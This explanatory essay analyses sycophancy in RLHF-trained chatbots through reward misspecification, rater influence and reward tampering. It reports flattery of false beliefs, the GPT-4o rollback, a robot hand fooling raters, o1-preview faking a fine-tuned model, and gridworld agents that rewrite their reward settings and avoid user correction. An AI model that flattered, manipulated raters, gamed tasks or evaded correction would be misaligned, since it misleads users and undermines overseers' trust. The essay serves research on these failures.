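# Sycophancy and influence on human raters: a fault in the objective, the feedback channel or the learned goal

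## How human judgments become a reward, and three places the process can fail

Sycophancy in an AI system is agreeing with, praising or validating a person beyond what the truth or the merits support. It is common in chatbots built on large language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that it often grows stronger during the stage of training that developers added to make the models behave better. In that stage, people judge the model's outputs, and their judgments supply the reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. A model can get a high reward by doing its job well, but also by flattering, misleading or changing the people who judge it.

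Writers on AI safety have classed this fault in different ways. The objective reading, as it can be called, is that the reward scores the wrong thing and the model exploits the mistake. The channel reading is that influence over a judge corrupts the process that produces the reward. The goal reading is that the model has learned to pursue approval. The label matters in practice because each reading calls for a different repair.

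### From a rating to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its appeal is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the pattern that later work on language models followed. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but the backflip it produced was much less elegant, according to OpenAI's post on the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

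The process starts with the policy, meaning the model being trained, considered as a rule for choosing outputs. In the 2017 experiments, the policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. Software cut the policy's behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and showed them in pairs to a rater, a person whose judgments of outputs are used in training. The raters were contractors, who worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

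No one could afford to have people judge everything a policy does, and Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1 percent of it. A second model covers the rest. This reward model learns from the raters' choices to predict the score they would give a new output. It does so through a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

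Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to output A. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a one-point lead predicts that 73 percent will choose the higher-scoring output. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula includes only which output people picked, not whether the task succeeded or the answer was true. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 percent chance that a rater responds at random, but this does not help with errors that are all in the same direction.

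Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices about as well. Other people had written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what those people wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could get this wrong.

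In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the starting model. In the ideal result, which Shapira and colleagues use in their analysis, the new probability of an output is its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β means that training gives more weight to high scores relative to staying close to the starting model.

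Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that two answers differ only in that one agrees with a user's mistaken belief and the other corrects it, and that 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeable one. The fitted scores then differ by about 0.4. If the starting policy gave each answer half the time, the trained policy gives the agreeable answer 60 percent of the time at β = 1, 88 percent at β = 5 and 98 percent at β = 10.

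It also matters which policy's outputs the raters see. Christiano and colleagues kept sending people new clips from the current policy throughout training. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from earlier versions of the model, and only the reward model scored the policy's outputs during the final training. A policy trained against a frozen reward model can find outputs that the reward model overrates and no person ever examines. Continuing feedback lets raters catch such errors, but it also shows the current policy's outputs to the people whose judgments will set its next reward.

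### When the rater is the user

Companies also train on the reactions of ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of replies receive one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Users react to a single reply rather than comparing two. A reply without a heart counts as a negative example, although most people who leave no heart have presumably expressed no opinion.

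The change of rater probably matters more than the change in format. A paid annotator reads someone else's question and follows the developers' instructions about what to value, while a user has no guidelines and judges the answer to their own question, with their own beliefs and feelings involved. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in exchanges about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The classifier also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom reward them.

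Han and colleagues make a serious argument for using hearts as a signal anyway, which is that annotators' preferences are also only a stand-in for what users want. They also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But a user's return doesn't show that the answers were right. When the team added the heart score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them in a live test. Its tone became more "positive and bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the team pushed the training too far, the model kept ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

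OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the shift to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift but did not isolate its effect, so the episode is only suggestive evidence about training on thumbs-up ratings.

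### Three ways for the reward and the aim to part

The score a policy receives in training, called the observed reward, can differ from the intended reward, which is the score its output would get if scoring tracked what the designers want. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use these terms in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to study agents that interfere with their own rewards. Training raises the observed reward, and it raises the intended reward only as far as the two move together. The problem is easiest to see in examples without a rater.

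OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a fault in the objective. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the course, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game counted the points correctly, but points were a poor substitute for finishing the race.

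Everitt and colleagues illustrate a fault in the feedback channel with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two squares on the grid, one for rocks and one for diamonds, set whether each object earns plus one or minus one, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its square. The settings wrongly favour rocks at the start, and a visit to the user's square would correct them. To maximise observed reward, an optimal agent in their model would stay away from the user, switch both settings to plus one and collect everything. Unlike the boat, this agent changes the scoring rule.

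In the remaining example, the reward is correct throughout. CoinRun is another simple video game, in which the agent gets ten points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agents had learned a goal that fitted the correct rewards in training but differed from the intended goal in new situations, a failure called goal misgeneralization. More varied training largely fixes it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels helped greatly, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later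 found it wherever it was placed.

The standard distinction between the boat and the grid world comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). An agent is reward gaming when it exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering when it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A more accurate reward model solves gaming in principle, but tampering may require protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback. Leike and colleagues list the reward model's code, the observations it works from and the feedback that trains it among the parts of the process open to interference. Because raters give that feedback, they are part of the process too. This makes sycophancy hard to classify, since every output that a rater reads has some influence on the feedback that the rater gives.

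### The hand in front of the camera

Failures become hard to classify once a person does the scoring, as a case from the 2017 work shows. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and human raters judged its attempts from video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI reports that the team addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

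On the objective reading, the objective rewarded the appearance of a grasp, and the policy found the easiest way to produce it. On the channel reading, the hand blocked the view the rater needed to judge the grasp, which corrupted the feedback that set the policy's reward. On the goal reading, the policy learned to pursue looking successful to the rater and would keep pursuing that goal in new situations.

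*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classes both the hand and the boat as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, and attributes the hand's behaviour to inaccurate human feedback. But the article also says that an objective can take the form of preferences "stored in the head of a human", and that an agent which manipulates those preferences is tampering with its reward. The video of the hand fits either description, and so does the repair, because the white lines made the reward more accurate and the rater harder to fool.

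### From agreement to changed wants

The hand's behaviour, like sycophancy, is a way for a model to get a better rating than its work deserves. It was not sycophantic in the ordinary sense, because the hand did not agree with or praise anyone. Behaviours of this kind differ in how much they alter the rater's situation.

Agreement alters the rater's state least, because the model endorses a belief the rater already holds. Shapira and colleagues use "sycophancy" narrowly, to mean agreement with a user's false belief, and note that other researchers include emotional validation and excessive praise. Praise affects how people feel about themselves and their work as well as what they think is true. The GPT-4o update went further, and OpenAI found that it was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes a shift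 in the rater's state from sycophancy, which it limits to agreement with a belief the user has expressed. The distinction is useful because a reply can put someone in a generous mood without endorsing anything they said.

In persuasive error, the model gives the rater a false belief they did not already hold. It argues for a wrong answer well enough that a rater without the time or skill to check it marks it as right. Concealment, as in the robot hand example, hides evidence the rater needs but does not change how they reason. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes the general danger that RLHF can reward an AI system for doing bad things that look better to evaluators than they are.

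In the most extreme case, the model changes what a person wants. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that gives traffic directions and is rewarded for satisfying its users. It could find them better routes or nudge them toward destinations that are easier to reach. Users who came to prefer the easier destinations would be satisfied and would sincerely rate the system highly.

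## Sycophancy as the result of a reward that scores the wrong thing

A model can get more reward by agreeing with people without changing what they want. Many people already tend to prefer answers that confirm what they think. A reward model trained on their choices will learn the same preference, and training will then push the policy further towards such answers. This reading of sycophancy places the fault in the objective, which uses raters' choices as the measure of a good answer. It assumes that raters' tastes and blind spots stay the same throughout training.

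Standard practice gives this reading some initial support. InstructGPT's final policy was trained against the reward model alone, after the raters had given their ratings, so it could not have raised its score by influencing them.

### From a preference to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically the view that the fault lies in the objective. They take prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each type, give information about how agreement ranks against correction.

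Run backwards, the Bradley-Terry formula turns raters' choices into a difference in scores:

r(agreeing) − r(correcting) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. If P is 60 percent, the difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. Real answers vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues average this quantity over all mixed pairs, weighting each answer by how often the starting model gives it. They call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic. When the raters' choices fit the formula and there is enough data, the statistic equals the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. A positive gap means that agreeing with a false belief gets a higher reward on average than correcting it.

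Raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a negative gap, because a few large negative score differences can outweigh many small positive ones. Suppose raters choose nine in ten agreeing answers over any correction 60 percent of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they choose it only 1 percent of the time. Overall, they choose agreement 54 percent of the time. But the difference in scores is +0.405 for the ordinary answers and about −4.6 for the bad ones, for an average of roughly −0.09.

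The formula may also describe the raters poorly. It scores every answer on a single scale, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that a large enough bias still guarantees a positive gap in such cases, and the bias needed grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. They also construct a case in which the bias statistic favours agreement but the fitted reward favours correction.

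### From a reward gap to a habit

Idealised training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by e^(βr), with β again setting the strength of training, and then divides by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The starting model's agreement rate is the average of A. The trained model's rate is the average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the first from the second gives

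change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Z is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance. Training increases sycophancy exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than its correcting answers. Raters affect this calculation only through r, which stays fixed throughout.

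Under light training, the agreement rate changes by approximately β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap, where p is the starting rate. Whether agreement rises or falls then depends only on the sign of the gap. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits, that sign depends only on the sign of the raters' bias.

Suppose all agreeing answers earn one reward, all correcting answers earn another, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that starts by agreeing with 30 percent of false beliefs has odds of 3 to 7. At β = 1, the odds rise to 4.5 to 7, an agreement rate of 39.1 percent. At β = 5, with the same rater preference, the multiplier is about 7.6 and the agreement rate reaches 76.5 percent.

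| Agreement rate before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 36.8% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 45.8% | 86.5% |
| 30% | 39.1% | 76.5% | 96.1% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that if a starting model has firm knowledge and almost never agrees with a false belief, training has very little to amplify. The top row supports this for light training, but under heavy training this protection fades because the multiplier grows exponentially.

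Heavier training can reverse the direction of the change. In the earlier example with one terrible agreeing answer in ten, the average gap is slightly negative, so very light training makes the model a little less sycophantic. By β = 1, however, the terrible answers have almost disappeared, the ordinary agreeing answers have become more common, and agreement has risen from 30 percent to about 37 percent. Shapira and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a few corrections with very high rewards come to dominate as β grows. The average gap is therefore a good guide only when training is light.

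A reward model can also affect behaviour without any training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance rule for this method, with the answer's rank in place of its reward. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, as in the 60 percent example, the selected answer is sycophantic whenever at least one of the N candidates is. If 30 percent of the model's answers are sycophantic before selection and it writes four candidates, the selected answer is sycophantic 76 percent of the time. The figure would be the same if raters preferred agreement by 51 to 49, because selection depends only on how the answers rank.

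### What reward models favour in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have such gaps. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test in which the user either suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct the user. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

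The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better within this range of sizes.

The team then checked whether the gaps predicted behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model answer them, and applied best-of-N selection. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on the full set of prompts, and it was more sycophantic afterwards.

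The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism, because it could easily have come out the other way. The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain. The two sets of instructions probably produced different styles as well as different content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might score the more encouraging tone higher. They did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts also fit the purpose poorly. In one printed sample, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that does not seem false.

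Even at face value, the figure means that these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The experiment also had no human raters, so it cannot show whether the gaps came from people's preferences or from errors in how the reward models learned them.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the classic evidence on raters in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed that five assistants of the time were sycophantic in several ways. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user challenged its answer. The researchers then looked for a cause in the human comparisons that developers used for training.

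"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, in terms of 23 features, such as whether a response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Any one feature changed the probability of a choice by at most about 6 percent. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also tended to prefer more truthful responses. Using these features alone, the statistical model predicted 71.3 percent of new choices correctly, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

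The effects on trained models were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select the best of up to 32 answers, some forms of sycophancy declined. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly slanted its feedback to suit the user and repeated the user's mistakes. It was already sycophantic before that stage began, so earlier training must explain part of the behaviour.

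Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed each one with answers that corrected it. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers similarly preferred the truth in general, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's belief and could not look anything up, so their errors more likely came from ignorance than from flattery. This fits well with the view that the objective is at fault, since a rater with no personal stake in a sycophantic answer can still reward it.

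In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) question how far such preferences explain sycophancy. They argue that agreement is often the right response, since a good assistant should confirm what a user says when it is correct. They used a language model to grade how strongly each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. They graded responses from HH-RLHF and two newer datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models' replies, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

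| Dataset | Preferred response more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for validation weak and argue that the results undercut the simple story in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. The small size of the preference is not a strong argument on its own, because training can produce a strong tendency from a preference of this size. Excluding ties, raters chose the more validating response about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, very close to the 60 percent in the worked example above.

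Their other, more serious point is that the preference for validating responses is often largest where the user is right. For valid factual claims, the more validating response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The datasets disagreed where the user was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less validating response. Shapira and colleagues' bias statistic covers only false beliefs, and this evidence suggests that its sign depends on who the raters are and what developers ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so the effect on model behaviour remains an inference.

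One training experiment used no human raters. An AI judge scored the outputs of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, according to a written rubric. Each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, had two rubrics, one prioritising the value and the other prioritising its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics plainly encouraged it. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

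After 1,000 training steps, every model trained on a rubric promoting a value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The average difference was 2.95 percentage points, up from 0.34 points at step 10. The effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a badly chosen reward is enough to increase sycophancy, since the training involved no person whose judgment the model could have altered.

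### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI published two accounts of it, which differ in emphasis. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In the second, from May 2, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that several changes acting together caused the problem. It names changes to incorporate user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually.

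This could happen when training combines several rewards. Suppose that the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than an agreeable one, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings scores the agreeable answer 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80 percent of the weight and the thumbs-up reward has 20 percent, the honest answer leads by 0.14. If the two have equal weight, the agreeable answer leads by 0.10. Changing only the weights therefore makes training increase sycophancy instead of reducing it. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published its weights.

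OpenAI's checks before launch had a similar weakness. The company ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model, and judged the results by those users' ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage. These measures depend on what users like, so they are unlikely to reveal a fault in a reward that has the same basis. The users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and the launch requirements didn't include a test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response.

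The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had clearly recognized the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode fits the view that the fault lies in the objective, though OpenAI did not isolate the cause.

OpenAI also said that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what it knows about a user, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect at the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in tests. They gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to elicit undue agreement. With no information about the user, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent. Adding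 a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Every model's rate rose, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

The users and profiles were artificial, so these results don't estimate how often people meet sycophancy in everyday use. But they do show that a faulty reward can't fully explain sycophancy, because adding a profile changes how often the model gives in without changing the reward or the trained model. The large differences between models also suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how sycophantic a model is.

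### Exploiting a reward without cheating on a task

Many writers would describe the GPT-4o episode as reward hacking. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two problems that need separate names. One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour that scores well under the training reward but that the developers don't want. The other is task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task given in the prompt.

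In one example of task gaming, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add random noise, so that the copy looked fine-tuned. This met the measure of success without achieving the stated goal.

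The post classes sycophancy as misspecified-reward exploitation. This requires only that training rewarded agreement more than the developers intended and that agreement became more common as a result. The label applies even if the model has no information about whether its answers were scored or how to raise the scores. It also applies when there is no test to cheat on, as is usually the case when someone asks a chatbot for an opinion on a business plan.

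A transcript is therefore not enough to diagnose sycophancy as misspecified-reward exploitation. The observer also has to know which reward the model trained on and what the developers wanted that reward to favour, whereas test tampering can be recognised as cheating without knowing how the model was made. The post also stresses that misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming can have different causes. A model can learn task gaming even when every outcome in training is labelled correctly, so fixing the reward will not necessarily stop it.

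Applied strictly, this definition leaves out some sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, and the post does not treat earlier training on text as having a reward that developers could misspecify. Shapira and colleagues' formula has the same limit. It explains why a model that already agrees with some false beliefs does so more often after training, but not how the model first picked up the tendency.

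The post describes one case that would blur its distinction. A reward seeker, meaning a model that chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, might work out that agreeing is an easy way to score well. Training would then be the task it was cheating on. The author knew of no such model when writing the post.

### Can a faithful reward model be misspecified?

Some would object to calling any of this misspecification, because a reward model's job is to predict what raters will choose. If raters prefer agreement, a model that scores agreement highly is doing that job. Shapira and colleagues come close to this view. They would regard a reward that favours wrong answers as a specification failure where a program can check the answer, as unit tests do for code. With human preferences, they describe the same tilt as a "statistical footprint" of the feedback, and they suggest that sycophancy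 is a feature of people's preferences and not a failure of reward modelling.

This is a fair defence of the reward model as a predictor, but it doesn't show that developers should maximise its predictions. In CoastRunners, too, the count was correct, but the researchers had chosen the wrong thing to count. Developers make a similar choice when they use ratings as a stand-in for good answers.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. Even a reward that perfectly copies the raters' preferences is therefore misspecified if the raters prefer a pleasing falsehood to the truth and the developers do not. The developers' half of that condition holds for GPT-4o, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.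 Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with padding and excessive politeness, as surface features that tend to accompany high scores, and put tampering with tests or camera angles in a different category.

The definition works only if there is a true objective apart from the ratings. A company that wanted only to please its users would have no grounds to complain about a sycophantic model, and it is debatable whether raters who prefer agreement are making an error. But most developers claim to want more than approval, so by their own standards the reward is wrong.

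The objection also depends on reward models copying raters faithfully, and there is little evidence that they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward model could generalise wrongly from correct ratings. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, raters will rightly favour responses that agree with the user. A reward model could learn from this to score agreement highly in general, even agreement with false claims that the raters would have rejected. It would then be failing to predict the raters' judgments, which is a fault even by the objector's standard.

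Sharma and colleagues note that if people prefer the truthful answer, developers could improve the reward model just by collecting more of their judgments. But if people prefer the agreeable one, more judgments of the same kind will only make the reward model better at reproducing that preference.

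## Influencing a rater as corruption of the feedback channel

The feedback-channel explanation focuses on how answers affect raters, whom the case for a faulty objective treats as fixed. An answer can change what a rater believes, how they feel and, over time, what they expect of a good answer. If such a change raises the ratings without improving the answers, then under this explanation the model has corrupted the process that produces its reward.

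The most developed form of this view is in a paper on reward tampering that exists in two quite different versions. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter wrote the 2019 version. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined them for the 2021 version, which also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Exploiting the reward process or changing it

The 2019 version keeps Leike and colleagues' distinction between reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward process, and reward tampering, which modifies that process. Everitt and colleagues also describe tampering as changing the objective to match the world, instead of earning reward the normal way, by making the world match the objective.

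An agent can tamper with the reward function, the feedback that trains that function, or the information the agent receives as input. Feedback tampering most obviously involves raters. The agent can stop its user from giving feedback while it continues to exploit a faulty reward, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises the reward without serving the user. In one hypothetical case, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds assures its user that people who ask for rocks will live in luxury in the afterlife. In others, an AI system gives its user a drug that makes people approve of anything, or plants false memories of good work that the user has not yet rewarded.

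These cases arise because the user keeps giving feedback. This is a sensible precaution because it lets the user correct reward gaming, but it also lets the agent raise its future reward by influencing the user.

The 2021 version treats feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, no longer as a separate type. This makes sense if ratings determine how the reward function scores things, because changing the ratings then changes the function. But it also raises the question, partly hidden in the older scheme, of whether a rater supplies feedback to the reward function or is part of it.

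### The intended and the implemented reward

To make the idea precise, the 2021 version puts the intended and observed rewards into symbols. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, and let Θ (theta) stand for the settings that decide how the reward function R scores a state. The designers have certain settings in mind, which are the intended parameter, Θ*. The settings in use at time t are the implemented parameter, Θ_t. The same state then has two rewards:

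intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*)

observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)

An agent can raise its observed reward by improving S_t, as the designers hope, or by changing Θ_t.

The implemented parameter can differ from the intended one without any tampering, because designers can get the settings wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore add conditions under which the designers expect the two to match. For example, if a user is supposed to correct the settings, the designers might expect a match once the user has had the chance to do so and nothing has changed the settings since. An agent that prevents those conditions from holding goes beyond exploiting someone else's mistake.

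In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the reward at each step is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the settings start reversed, and they stay so until the agent flips them or visits the user. Suppose that there are three rocks and one diamond, as in the 2019 drawing of the grid, and that the goal area has room for all of them. Once the objects are in place, the agent earns the following at every step:

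| Strategy | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone and collect the rocks | −1 | +1 | 3 | −3 |
| Visit the user and collect the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, make both settings +1 and collect everything | +1 | +1 | 4 | −2 |

An agent that collects the rocks and leaves the settings alone is gaming the reward, since it exploits a mistake that it did not make. But it can earn more by stepping on the diamond square, after which every object in the goal area earns a point. Over a long enough episode, the optimal strategy is to do this and stay away from the user, because a visit would turn the rocks back into a penalty. The agent considers only the observed reward, so it follows this strategy even though the intended reward has become negative.

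In the 2019 version of the example, the settings are correct from the start. The agent still does best by flipping the rock setting and filling the goal area with everything, so a correct initial reward doesn't prevent tampering if the agent can reach the settings. The 2021 version adds an initial mistake and a user who can fix it, so it also covers the case where an agent benefits from avoiding correction.

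Another example from 2019 is closer to a rater's situation. The agent doesn't know whether its user wants rocks, diamonds, both or neither, and it can ask either an expert or a fool. The expert reports what the user wants, while the fool is happy with anything. A naive reward model treats either one's answer as correct. With the same four objects, and each kind equally likely to be wanted or unwanted, asking the expert earns an average of 2 points per step in both observed and intended reward. Asking the fool always earns an observed reward of 4 points, but the intended reward averages zero.

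Everitt and colleagues count asking the fool as feedback tampering, even though the agent only chooses whose opinion will train the reward model and does nothing to change the fool or the expert. A chatbot could do something similar without changing anyone's mind, if its style encouraged easily pleased users to leave ratings and discouraged demanding ones.

### Why the definition needs more than a record of behaviour

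Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each state. In the 2021 version, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a standard MDP is not enough to determine whether an agent is tampering.

The gridworld shows why. The positions of the rocks and diamonds are part of the state, and the two settings can be part of it as well. Writing the combined state as (S_t, Θ_t), one can define a new reward function that looks at the whole of it:

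R̄(S_t, Θ_t) = R(S_t; Θ_t)

R̄ never changes. Stepping on the diamond square moves the agent to a state with higher reward, just as pushing a diamond into the goal area does in the intended game. The behaviour and the rewards are the same as before, but the description no longer identifies any tampering. To identify it, someone has to specify which part of the state belongs to the reward process and what its settings should be. Those are facts about the designers' intentions, which can't be learned by watching the agent.

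The same difficulty is worse with raters. A complete log of a chatbot's answers and ratings might show approval rising over several months. But no one could tell from the log whether the chatbot had been serving its users better or making them easier to please, unless they had an independent view of what those users should have approved.

A related approach describes the gap between true and observed feedback directly. Everitt and others had proposed a "corrupt reward" version of the MDP in 2017, in which the agent sees the reward only after a corruption function has altered it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, extended this to feedback of any kind, including demonstrations and advice. In their version,

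observed feedback = c(state, query, true feedback)

where the query is whatever the agent has asked about and c is the corruption function. The 2017 work used "corruption" for rewards that were wrong from the start as well as for rewards that the agent had interfered with. Kumar and colleagues separate these. Feedback is accurate if what the designer supplies represents their true preferences, and secure if it reaches the agent unaltered. To isolate tampering, they assume that feedback is accurate and drop only the assumption that it is secure.

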